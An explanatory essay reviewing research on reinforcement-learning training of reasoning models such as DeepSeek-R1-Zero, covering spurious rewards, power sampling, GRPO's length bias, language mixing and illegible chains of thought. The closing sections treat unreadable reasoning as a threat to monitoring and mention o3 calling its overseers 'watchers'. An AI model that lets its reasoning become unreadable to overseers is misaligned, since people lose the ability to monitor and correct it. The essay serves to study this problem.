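Some gains in accuracy don't depend on rewarding correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replacing the usual reward with progressively worse ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
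| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random and wrong rewards did little for Llama and OLMo-2 models, and made some of them worse. Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to a behaviour that the Qwen2.5-Math models showed before reinforcement learning. In 65% of its responses, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code and then made up the output, since it could not run the code. These responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Random rewards raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%.

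If both accuracies had stayed the same, that change would have raised the overall score by about 10 points, roughly half of the gain. When Shao and colleagues made the model start with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points with no training. The same opening cut the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of coin-toss rewards to GRPO's clip term, since random advantages should otherwise average out to zero. With a limit of 20% in each direction, the term cancels updates that would move a token's probability further past the limit, but not updates that would move it back. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never become 20% more likely, since that would take it above 1, so clipping can only help it recover from a fall. A token with a probability of 0.02 can reach either limit. Random updates would therefore tend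 to favour what the model was already likely to write. In Shao and colleagues' runs without clipping, performance rose or fell by chance.

In June 2025, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism behind the gains from random rewards to future work. Their February 2026 revision presents the clipping bias as the explanation and adds that such gains can arise without "genuine capability improvements". *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the research on faulty rewards, describes the question as still open. One of the studies it covers calculates that the clipping bias is too small to matter and finds gains in some models outside the Qwen family.

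Another explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math's training data included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random and wrong rewards push the model towards retrieving memorised answers. In Shao and colleagues' results, random rewards raised the score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models' training data, none of the substitutes for correct-answer rewards raised the score by more than 4.5 points.

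In replications of R1-Zero built on Qwen models, a large rise in accuracy is poor evidence that the reward taught the model anything. A model trained with random rewards reached 70.8% on MATH-500, but Liu and colleagues got 69.0% from the same base model just by removing the prompt template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat its base model prompted with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

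Memorised questions also complicate Yue and colleagues' comparison, because most of their models were Qwen models too. A base model that has memorised an answer may produce it in one of several hundred attempts, which would raise its score at large k without any reasoning.

Correct rewards were still useful. When trained with them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B first wrote more code, then less as its reasoning in ordinary language improved. Llama and OLMo-2 models gained much more from correct rewards than from random ones.

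### Getting the gains without training

If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's likely solutions more likely, sampling differently from the base model should give similar results. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* using power sampling. They raised the probability of each complete response to the power of 4, which makes likely responses much more likely relative to the rest.

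Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which is the usual way to make a model's output less random. Lowering the temperature sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose one opening leads to a single response with probability 0.4, and another leads to two responses with probability 0.3 each. With the same power of 4, low-temperature sampling selects the first opening only about 16% of the time, because the second has a combined probability of 0.6. Power sampling selects the first opening 61% of the time, because that opening leads to the most likely complete response.

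Nobody can calculate the probabilities of all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximate the result by repeatedly rewriting part of a response from a random point. They accept or reject each rewrite according to the probability the base model assigns to it. The procedure never checks whether the answer is correct.

| Accuracy on MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 49.8% |
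| Low temperature | 69.0% | 62.8% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 70.6% |
| After GRPO | 78.5% | 74.0% |

Lowering the temperature alone recovered two-thirds of GRPO's gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and power sampling recovered 87%, though it generated almost nine times as many tokens. On HumanEval, a programming test outside GRPO's training data, power sampling beat GRPO on both models. It also kept the base model's variety, so its pass@k stayed above GRPO's for every k greater than 1. These results suggest that a base model can do considerably more than ordinary sampling shows.

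The results from sampling are less convincing on hard problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base using power sampling with a zero-RL version of the same model. On MATH-500, power sampling raised the base model's accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while the zero-RL version reached 84.4%. On AIME questions, power sampling brought no consistent gain over always choosing the most likely next token.

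Zhang and colleagues then generated responses with the base model but substituted the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This replaced about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy on 120 AIME questions from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Starting the base model's responses with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered about a third of the gain by itself. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" could not take the place of the trained model's later tokens.

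So the base model could do nearly all of the work but needed help with a small number of decisions. This also weakens an argument by Yue and colleagues, who found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's responses to two AIME questions, and inferred that the base model could already produce those responses. They averaged over all the tokens in a response, and that average can be high even if the response depends on a few choices the base model would seldom make.

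The mixed system also solved 67.5% of the AIME questions at least once in 256 attempts, against 61.4% for the trained model. Its variety came from the base model, so at least some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues describe seems unnecessary for the gain in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues still say it is unresolved whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities.

### What is known about R1-Zero itself

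All of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and V3-Base has 671 billion. For R1-Zero, there are only DeepSeek's own results and people's interpretations of them.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, reviewed the *Nature* paper. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, he interprets the training as making the right answer V3-Base's top guess when it is among the model's first 15 or so guesses at a problem. If those guesses are all wrong, "there is no learning signal whatsoever". On this view, DeepSeek succeeded because its base model was already good at guessing.

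This limit holds for a single update but is less strict over a whole run. By step 8,000, training has changed the model from V3-Base, and what it has learned from easier questions may let it reach the right answer to a harder one within its 16 attempts for the first time. The dispute is over whether this happened often in R1-Zero's run.

Kambhampati also objects that the reward applied to every token in a successful response, including tangents and dead ends, so it is "strange" to conclude that the model "learned something about the process". He is right that the reward for a single response doesn't separate useful steps from useless ones. But the resulting errors tend to cancel over many responses, so an outcome reward can still shape the process. He also argues that a fixed set of questions can't distinguish reasoning from memory. This applies more to AIME 2024 than to the Chinese olympiad,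 which is more recent than V3-Base's training data.

None of these studies compared V3-Base with R1-Zero at large k, although DeepSeek released both models. Sampling each model 1,024 times per question on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 would produce about 61,000 responses, roughly 1% of what DeepSeek generated during the run. A newer exam would be better, since neither model could have seen its answers.

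## Why the responses grew longer

Liu and colleagues compared the lengths of V3-Base's and R1-Zero's responses to the same 500 MATH questions. The average correct response grew from 621 characters to 4,965 and the average wrong one from 1,039 to 8,206, both roughly eightfold increases. Guo and colleagues write that R1-Zero's increase in thinking time was "driven only by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". On this reading, the model wrote more because longer reasoning led to more correct answers.

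Harder questions could also lengthen the average response, even if the model stayed the same, because DeepSeek's length curve averages over the questions in each training batch. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that average length rose quickly in runs that picked partly solved questions to train on, and that models often write almost up to the length limit when they can't solve a question. But Liu and colleagues compared V3-Base and R1-Zero on the same questions, so most of the eightfold increase must come from a change in the model.

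### Dividing by response length

Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO itself can make responses longer. In the version of the objective they analyse, which leaves out the penalty for moving away from a reference model, the algorithm divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, |oᵢ|:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min( ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) ]

Here ρᵢₜ is the probability ratio for a single token. The division spreads a response's advantage over its tokens, so each token in a long response gets less of it. With 4 correct responses out of 16, as in the earlier example, the weights per token are:

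| Response | Advantage | Per token, 500 tokens | Per token, 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.00116 | −0.000116 |
| Correct | +1.73 | +0.00346 | +0.000346 |

Suppose the model has made a mistake it won't recover from, and can give a wrong answer after either 500 tokens or 5,000. Without the division by response length, the token that leads to stopping and the token that leads to carrying on would both get −0.58, so training would favour neither. With the division, the token that leads to stopping gets ten times the penalty, so training shifts the model towards carrying on. When the answer is correct, stopping early gets ten times the credit instead. Liu and colleagues conclude that GRPO favours shorter responses when they are correct and longer ones when they are wrong.

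The push towards brevity exactly offsets the push towards length if long responses are as common among the correct answers as among the wrong ones. This is because the advantages in a group always add up to zero (4 × 1.73 and 12 × 0.58 are both about 6.9).

*Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard training questions favour longer responses because the model gets more of them wrong. But a larger number of wrong responses isn't enough by itself. If one response in 16 is correct, it gets +3.87 and the 15 wrong ones get −0.26 each, so the totals again cancel. The correct and wrong responses must also differ in some other way, such as in their lengths or in how many of each the clip term removes.

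Some experimental evidence supports the idea that wrong responses drive the growth. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that the division should favour shorter responses if a model trains only on its correct responses, and longer ones if it trains only on its wrong ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both kinds of response than when it used only correct ones.

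### What happened without the division

Liu and colleagues' corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant instead of the response's length and drops the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. They compared it with ordinary GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with R1-Zero's template and a reward for correct answers.

At first, responses grew longer under both algorithms as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, they kept growing only under GRPO. On five sets of test problems, wrong responses were much shorter under Dr. GRPO than under GRPO, while accuracy was similar.

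The same contrast appeared in a Llama model with extra pretraining on mathematics. Dr. GRPO largely removed the growth in length, which had accompanied rising accuracy under GRPO and could easily suggest that the model was learning to reason at length. Accuracy could still improve a good deal under Dr. GRPO. Llama-3.2-3B-FineMath, one of the Llama models with extra mathematics, rose from 18.4% to 38.0% on MATH-500.

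So an outcome reward can lengthen responses without the bias, at least while accuracy is improving. The growth that continued after accuracy stalled is harder to attribute to better reasoning. But Dr. GRPO changed two parts of the algorithm at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the length division.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that the same division can have the opposite effect. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which handles images as well as text, with GRPO and with a related algorithm, GSPO, keeping everything else the same. Responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.

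GSPO also divides by length, but its clip term drops whole responses rather than single tokens. With the settings that Liu, Yin and colleagues used, it dropped more wrong responses than correct ones. Correct responses therefore dominated the updates, and dividing by length favoured the short correct ones. When they multiplied each response's contribution by its length to cancel the division, responses grew faster and accuracy on AIME 2024 was up to 6.9% higher than with GSPO.

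Cancelling the division therefore lengthened responses under GSPO, whereas Dr. GRPO had shortened them. Liu, Yin and colleagues also consider the bias "not very significant" in GRPO itself, because its positive and negative contributions roughly balance. Their view conflicts with that of Liu and colleagues on how much the bias matters in practice, which may depend on the model and the questions.

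### Whether the bias affected R1-Zero

The formula DeepSeek published for R1-Zero does not divide by response length. It uses the probability of the whole response, so every token gets the full advantage however long the response is. If DeepSeek implemented the formula exactly as published, the length bias Liu and colleagues described played no part in R1-Zero's training.

The original GRPO objective, from *DeepSeekMath*, includes the division. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published a month before R1-Zero's release, already gave the version without it. DeepSeek may have changed the algorithm between the two papers, or only written it more compactly.

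Code also doesn't always match the published formula. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, and found that all five divided by response length, although the standard PPO formula does not. The five included the code for Open-Reasoner-Zero and for an earlier project by Zeng and colleagues, so some of the replications that reported growing responses may have had the bias too. Determining whether R1-Zero's training had it would require the code DeepSeek used for the run.

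V3-Base's wrong responses were 1.67 times as long as its correct ones, and R1-Zero's were 1.65 times as long. If the bias had caused most of the growth, wrong responses should have lengthened much more than correct ones, so these ratios are indirect evidence that it was not the main cause. They are not decisive, because a habit of writing at length that developed in wrong responses could have spread to correct ones. R1-Zero also correctly answers hard questions that V3-Base got wrong, and these probably raise the average length of its correct responses.

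DeepSeek acknowledges another way the choice of algorithm affects length. PPO usually subtracts a penalty from the reward at every token for moving away from the reference model. Guo and colleagues write in their supplement that these penalties add up over a response, which may discourage longer responses. GRPO applies the penalty separately from the reward. By DeepSeek's account, R1-Zero's responses were therefore freer to grow than they might have been under PPO, but this doesn't explain why the model wrote more.

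### The change in the length limit

DeepSeek also raised the maximum response length partway through the run, from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 at step 8,200, according to the Methods section of the *Nature* paper. Guo and colleagues write that "as a result" both performance and response length jumped substantially at that step. This contradicts the statement in their main text that no external modification drove the growth.

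A length limit can discourage long reasoning, because a response that is cut off before it gives an answer usually scores zero for accuracy, even if the reasoning was sound. *PAEC* (2026), which used a limit of 3,072 tokens, much lower than R1-Zero's, reports that about a tenth of responses hit the limit at the start of training and acknowledges that this may select against long responses. When DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's limit, responses of 40,000 or 50,000 tokens could earn a reward for the first time.

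Some of the jump in length may have happened without any learning. If 10% of responses had been hitting the old limit and would otherwise have averaged 50,000 tokens, doubling the limit would have immediately added about 1,700 tokens to the overall average.

Some of the jump in accuracy could likewise have come from responses that now had room to finish. But DeepSeek's supplement gives a limit of 32,768 tokens for its benchmark tests. If that limit also applied to the AIME tests during training, the jump can't have come from extra room in the tests, and the model must have learned something from the longer training responses.

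DeepSeek also raised the length limit around the time the model's use of "wait" surged, after step 8,000, but DeepSeek's explanation of the surge doesn't mention the new limit. The higher limit could have increased the count just by making responses longer, or by letting the model finish late re-checks and be rewarded for them.

Raising the response limit at step 8,200 can't explain where "wait" came from, since R1-Zero was already using the word occasionally. It also can't explain most of the growth in length, because responses had gone from hundreds of tokens to thousands under the old limit. But it makes the late surge in "wait" much weaker evidence of a spontaneous change in how the model reasons. Counting the word per 1,000 tokens just before and after the change would help show whether the new limit caused the surge, as would a second run that kept the old limit to the end.

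### Evidence that longer reasoning helps

DeepSeek's main evidence that longer reasoning is useful comes from R1, not R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues tested R1 on 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. It solved 61.8% of them, using an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem. It used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the easiest problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest, and it tends to use fewer than 100 on a question like 1 + 1.

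DeepSeek compared R1 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that doesn't produce long chains of thought by default. GPT-4o solved 24.7% of the problems using an average of 711 tokens. Taking its most common answer from 16 attempts barely helped, even though the attempts together used more tokens than R1. DeepSeek's explanation is that separate attempts can't build on one another, whereas a model writing one long response can detect a failed approach and try another.

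The comparison gives some reason to think that one long chain of thought helps more than many short ones. But R1 and GPT-4o differ in pretraining and much else besides length, so the comparison doesn't show how much of R1's lead comes from writing more.

The relationship between length and difficulty is also weaker evidence than it first appears. A model may write a lot without benefit when it is stuck, and it gets stuck more often on hard problems. DeepSeek reduced this problem by counting tokens only in correct responses. R1's correct responses to hard problems were long, but shorter ones might also have succeeded. R1 had also learned from hundreds of thousands of long examples, so its habits may differ from R1-Zero's.

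Shortening a model's reasoning is a better test of whether the extra length helps. Qwen3-8B became less accurate when Kang and colleagues stopped it at its first answer, so at least some of the later text was useful to that model. For R1-Zero, the only evidence is that accuracy on the hardest MATH questions rose over the same run in which responses lengthened. That fits DeepSeek's explanation, but both could have risen without one causing the other.

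### When longer responses stop helping

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, varied length more directly. They trained several copies of the same model with penalties of different strengths for long responses, then compared the results. One of their methods used this reward:

reward = correctness − β × length × max(accuracy on the question, 1/G)

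Correctness is 1 or 0, G is the number of responses in the group, and a larger β penalizes length more. The penalty is strongest on questions that the model usually gets right, so the model can write longer responses to hard ones with less penalty.

In many tests, accuracy rose with response length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. The clearest case is a zero-RL experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base. With no length penalty, the trained model averaged more than 12,000 tokens per response and solved 19.5% of AIME 2024 questions. With the best penalty, it averaged about 6,600 tokens and solved 24.7%. The pattern didn't hold for Qwen3-1.7B, where the version with no penalty did as well as the best penalised version, or slightly better.

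The unpenalised run divided by the total number of tokens in the group rather than by each response's length, so every token in the group had equal weight. The length bias that Liu and colleagues described therefore can't explain why the model wrote almost twice as much as was useful.

Nohara and colleagues found that as responses grew longer, the model's most common answer to a question was correct more often, but individual responses also differed from that answer more often. Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 5 questions out of 10, and 55% of its responses to each question give that answer. A version that writes longer responses gets 6 right, but only 40% of its responses give the most common answer. Ignoring any correct responses that differ from the most common answer, single-response accuracy falls from 27.5% to 24%, while majority-vote accuracy rises from 50% to 60%.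 Longer reasoning can therefore improve the result of a majority vote even when it makes a single response less likely to be correct.

Accuracy can also improve while responses get shorter. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that length and performance generally rose together in its experiments, but that in mathematics performance tended to improve while length was falling, as it did between steps 480 and 550 of one ordinary run. A model might first find a solution by trying many things, then learn to reach it more directly.

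In some runs, responses did not grow longer overall. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median responses from Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B became shorter during reinforcement learning, even with accurate rewards. The paper suggests that shorter responses may help the models finish within the length limit. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with ordinary GRPO to answer questions about sound ended up writing almost nothing before its answer.

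The training questions can determine whether responses grow longer or shorter. When Liu, Yin and colleagues used GSPO to train on a set of questions about charts, diagrams and other images, responses became much shorter. When they added a set of mathematics problems that required more complex reasoning, responses grew longer.

Length isn't a reliable sign of self-checking either, since Zeng and colleagues found that longer responses did not always contain more verification.

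Outcome rewards do not inherently lengthen reasoning. Several conditions in R1-Zero's run favoured growth, including competition problems that take many steps, a base model whose responses started out short, and a length limit far above that starting point. These conditions make DeepSeek's explanation plausible for much of the growth before step 8,200. But doubling the limit contributed to the later jump, and DeepSeek's results don't show how much of the added text R1-Zero needed.

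## Language mixing and unreadable reasoning

R1-Zero's long responses were often hard to read. DeepSeek reported endless repetition and switches between English and Chinese, and it built R1 partly to fix these problems. Unreadable reasoning is a safety problem as well as an inconvenience, because developers hope to catch a model planning something harmful by reading its chain of thought.

An outcome reward does not depend on how the reasoning is written, so it neither encourages nor discourages legibility. If the reasoning becomes less readable during training, something other than the reward must be causing the change.

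### Drift or advantage

Readability could drift because DeepSeek's weak penalty did little to keep R1-Zero writing like its base model. Alternatively, less readable text might work better. A Chinese term may take fewer tokens than its English equivalent, or the base model may have learned a method mainly from Chinese textbooks. Responses that switch language at the right moment would then be correct more often, and training would select for switching.

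Making a model keep to one language should lower its accuracy if the mixing helps, but hardly change it if the mixing comes from drift.

The test is fairest when the restriction applies throughout training, because the model can then learn to do the same work in one language. A finished model that was trained using two languages may lose accuracy when one is blocked, even if it would have done just as well had it trained with one from the start. A loss of accuracy in a finished model is therefore ambiguous, but if accuracy doesn't fall, that is good evidence that the mixing contributed little to it.

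Guo and colleagues suspect that R1-Zero mixed languages because V3-Base's training data are mostly Chinese and English. This would explain which languages it mixed, but it doesn't establish whether reinforcement learning made switching more common.

### How often R1-Zero switched languages

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, counted switches between English and Chinese in responses to the MATH-500 problems, ignoring formulas. They gave each model the problems in both languages. The table shows the results for the Chinese versions.

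| Model | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 32.2% | 9.95 | 2.53% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

R1-Zero switched languages less often than its base model and less often than R1, which DeepSeek had rewarded for staying in one language. Neither R1-Zero nor R1 switched at all on the English versions. But a larger share of R1-Zero's tokens were in the other language, so its few switches probably led to longer passages, while R1 mostly inserted single words or short phrases.

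Li and colleagues note that this contradicts DeepSeek's account, and suggest that the reason may be their use of greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. A model with a 0.1% chance of switching languages at each of 1,000 points in a response would switch at least once in about 63% of its responses if it sampled tokens at random, but in none under greedy decoding. R1-Zero may therefore have mixed languages much more often during training, when DeepSeek sampled tokens to get varied responses, than it did in this test.

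The comparison with V3-Base is also unreliable. The base model often continued into irrelevant text instead of stopping, so Li and colleagues leave it out of their interpretation. Still, the only published counts for both models provide no evidence that reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's rate of mixing above V3-Base's. A better comparison would sample both models at random and count switches only up to the first answer.

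The evidence that reinforcement learning increases language mixing comes from other models. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, switched languages on 77.4% of the Chinese problems, compared with 8.8% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant of the same size. Li and colleagues also followed a small reasoning model, Tina-Open-RS1, through its training. Mixing rose steadily, and among responses to the same question, those that mixed languages were correct more often than those that didn't, so GRPO reinforced them. Selection for mixing would produce this pattern, but the mixed responses could also have succeeded for another reason, such as trying a second approach. GRPO would then have reinforced the switching only because it occurred in those responses.

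The switches seem to have several causes. QwQ-32B-Preview most often switched for a short phrase, sometimes one that took fewer tokens in the other language. For example, "undefined" takes one token, while two Chinese equivalents take two each. The model also used English for technical terms such as "Pythagorean identity", and inserted stock phrases such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer" in Chinese reasoning. The stock phrases look more like habits learned from English text than choices that help solve the problem. Sometimes the model changed language completely when it got stuck, but it often still failed to solve the problem.

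### Rewarding one language during training

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek tested a reward for language consistency, defined as the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. They ran the test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, not R1-Zero. This 7-billion-parameter model had already learned to reason from DeepSeek's examples, and they trained it with reinforcement learning both with and without the reward.

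Language consistency gradually deteriorated without the language reward and stayed stable with it. Accuracy on mathematics was about the same in both runs, but accuracy on programming was slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek accepted this small loss to make the output more readable.

The way GRPO scales rewards may help explain why the language reward reduced performance so little. Suppose all 16 responses to a question are correct, but half are entirely in the target language and half have 2% of their words in another. If the language and accuracy rewards have equal weight, the total rewards are 2.00 and 1.98. Their standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1, and the training signal comes entirely from the small difference in language. If only 4 of the 16 responses are correct, the same difference changes a response's advantage by only about 0.05, while the advantage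 of a correct answer is about 2.3 higher than that of a wrong one. The language reward therefore acts mostly on questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and has little effect where accuracy varies.

The programming result is weak evidence that mixing helps a model reason, though some researchers have read it that way. The loss was slight, it appeared on one of two tests, and DeepSeek doesn't report repeating the runs to see how much they vary by chance. Adding a second goal to the reward could also lower accuracy a little by itself. Drift would explain why mixing spread when nothing opposed it and why preventing it barely lowered accuracy, but a small benefit from mixing would explain both about as well.

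The experiment also does not show whether R1-Zero would have lost more or less accuracy under a language reward than the 7-billion-parameter model did. That model had imitated many worked examples before this training, so it started from a readable style that R1-Zero never had.

A language reward can also fail to make text readable. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examines M-Thinker, a model trained with a language detector that judged whether each response as a whole was in the target language. A stronger model also rewarded M-Thinker for the quality of its reasoning. The trained model often wrote poor text in the target language, mixed with Chinese and English words. It had apparently learned to use just enough of the target language to pass the detector while relying on the languages it reasoned in best. This is less likely to work against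 DeepSeek's reward, which counts individual words, but fluent-looking nonsense in one language would still receive the full language reward.

### Blocking a language in a finished model

Li and colleagues prevented QwQ-32B-Preview from generating English tokens when it answered Chinese questions, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 5.6 percentage points (p = 0.0017). They conclude that language mixing is a strategic reasoning behaviour rather than just a by-product of multilingual training.

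But the same restriction raised accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam. Li and colleagues suggest that the model reasons better in Chinese on these questions, which appear mostly in Chinese in its training data, yet still switches to English out of habit. They trained a small classifier to predict whether a switch would be beneficial, neutral or harmful, and using it to guide the model's choices raised accuracy by up to 2.92 points. This gain suggests that the model had not learned to switch only when it helped.

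The 5.6-point loss may also overstate how much the mixing helped. The restriction blocked the English technical terms and stock phrases it had learned to use, so the model had to write text unlike any it had produced in training. A version trained in Chinese from the start might have done better.

In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on three models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning. The task was a logic puzzle in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie, given in English and translated into five other languages. They restricted the models by script rather than language, for example by allowing only Latin letters or only Chinese characters.

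For puzzles in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, forcing the models to reason in Latin or Chinese script improved accuracy considerably. Reasoning in Latin script improved accuracy on Hindi puzzles by 44 to 115%. Restricting the models to the puzzle's own script gave the worst results. For English, French and Chinese puzzles, the models were about as accurate when restricted to the puzzle's own script as when they could use any script, but forcing them to use Chinese script for English and French puzzles, or Latin script for Chinese puzzles, reduced accuracy.

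These results show that the choice of language matters a great deal, but they don't show that mixing helps. Allowing both Latin and Chinese script was no better than allowing only one. In English and Chinese, the two languages R1-Zero trained in, staying in one script barely reduced performance. This differs from Li and colleagues' result on MATH-500, perhaps because mathematics relies more on English terms than puzzles about liars do, or because QwQ-32B-Preview had come to depend more on switching.

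Wang and colleagues also found that mixing increased with the number of characters in the puzzle, and was more common in science and mathematics than in other subjects. A model that mixes more on harder problems will tend to mix more in wrong answers, even if the mixing does no harm. This complicates the results of a larger study. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) covers more than 80,000 chains of thought and finds that dense switching correlates with wrong answers, while accurate switching and reasoning mostly in English correlate with right ones. Dense switching may cause errors, or may just be more common when the model's reasoning has already gone wrong.

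Language mixing can increase without an outcome reward directly causing it. Wang and colleagues measured mixing by the entropy of the languages in each response, which is zero if the response uses only one. For the 70-billion-parameter model, average entropy rose from 0.07 to 0.23 after DeepSeek fine-tuned it on R1's reasoning. DeepSeek used only supervised fine-tuning, with no outcome reward. The model may have learned to use more English and Chinese because its training examples did.

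Wang and colleagues did not test R1-Zero because they lacked the computing resources.

### Jose's study of unreadable text

Language mixing is a mild form of unreadability, because someone who knows both languages can still follow the argument. Text that no one can follow would be a much bigger problem for people trying to monitor a model.

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) looked for such text in 14 models. Ten were reasoning models, including R1-Zero, R1, QwQ and six versions of Anthropic's Claude. The other four included DeepSeek-V3 and two models fine-tuned on R1's reasoning. The models answered science questions from GPQA Diamond without the multiple-choice options. Jose split each chain of thought into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had GPT-4o score each chunk, with higher scores for less legible text. Jose considered text scoring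 above 5 already fairly difficult to monitor.

R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30 and QwQ 3.78. Their chains of thought usually began clearly and became less legible before a coherent final answer. In one chemistry response, R1 wrote "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one" shortly before giving its answer. Claude's reasoning was much more legible, and DeepSeek-V3 almost never wrote illegible text. Because DeepSeek-V3 shares a base model with R1 and R1-Zero, Jose inferred that reinforcement learning had probably caused the difference.

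To find out whether the models used the illegible text, Jose cut off QwQ's reasoning where it became illegible and made the model answer immediately. The number of wrong answers rose by 36%. Repeating the test with much smaller chunks gave similar results.

This shows that something after the cut was useful, but not that the illegible words were. The cut also removed any later readable reasoning and the chance to keep working on the problem. Stopping a model early can reduce accuracy even when every word is readable, as Kang and colleagues found with Qwen3-8B.

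Jose also sampled 100 responses from QwQ to each question and measured the correlation between legibility and correctness. It averaged close to zero (0.061), and was positive on some questions and negative on others. If QwQ's illegible text were a private code that worked better than ordinary language, its illegible responses should have been correct more often than its legible ones.

Jose therefore considered a hidden code unlikely and thought the text was more likely vestigial. On this account, a word may help trigger the next step of a calculation without expressing any part of it, and the outcome reward reinforces the word along with everything else in a successful response. The rest of the sentence can then become incoherent without affecting the answer.

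### A second test of R1

Most people run R1 through hosting companies, and a badly configured server can produce garbled text. In April 2026 the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated Jose's R1 experiment with the same code but a different host (*R1 CoT illegibility revisited*). Both hosts appear to have stored the model's parameters at the same reduced precision.

| R1 on 100 GPQA questions, three responses each | Original host | New host |
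|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No response from the new host scored above 5. The model also became more accurate, which suggests that the original host was running a damaged version of R1 rather than a more faithful one. Accuracy improved most on the questions that had produced the least legible text. On questions with an average score of at least 7, R1 was wrong 78% of the time with the original host and 48% with the new one.

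Jose found this convincing and replied that the paper "doesn't substantiate some of its claims and conclusions with good evidence". Jose also acknowledged that GPT-4o had given high scores to some passages that were merely difficult, but thought the results for Qwen models probably depended less on the host.

Jose found that models returned to coherent text in their final answers, which still doesn't fit neatly with a server fault, because nostalgebraist says that a misconfigured server can garble the answers too. Small errors might build up over a long chain of thought and have less effect on a short answer, but neither Jose nor nostalgebraist tested this.

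The new test covers only R1. R1-Zero's original score was just 0.29 higher than R1's, so a faulty server could account for most of that score too. The score could also be largely genuine, since DeepSeek found R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read when running the model on its own machines. To find out which is true, someone would need to repeat the R1-Zero part of Jose's study on a server that reproduces the model's published accuracy.

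The comparison with Claude is also less informative than it seemed, because some of the gap in legibility may have come from the quality of the hosting. A fault at an outside host can affect any model whose parameters are public, but Anthropic controls how its own models run.

### Whether drift is the default

In 2026, AI safety researchers argued on online forums about whether outcome rewards make reasoning unreadable unless developers take steps to prevent it. Those who expected this compared the reasoning to hurried personal notes, whose abbreviations and private meanings few people besides the writer understand. Sceptics thought reasoning might or might not stay readable, depending on the model's starting point and the details of its training. Neither side expected models to invent an entire language.

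The best evidence for drift comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Published samples of its chain of thought contain phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The word "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text, and odd words like these were more common on GPQA questions than in tests of whether the model would deceive people. Readers could work out what at least some of them meant, such as "watchers", which o3 used for the people overseeing it.

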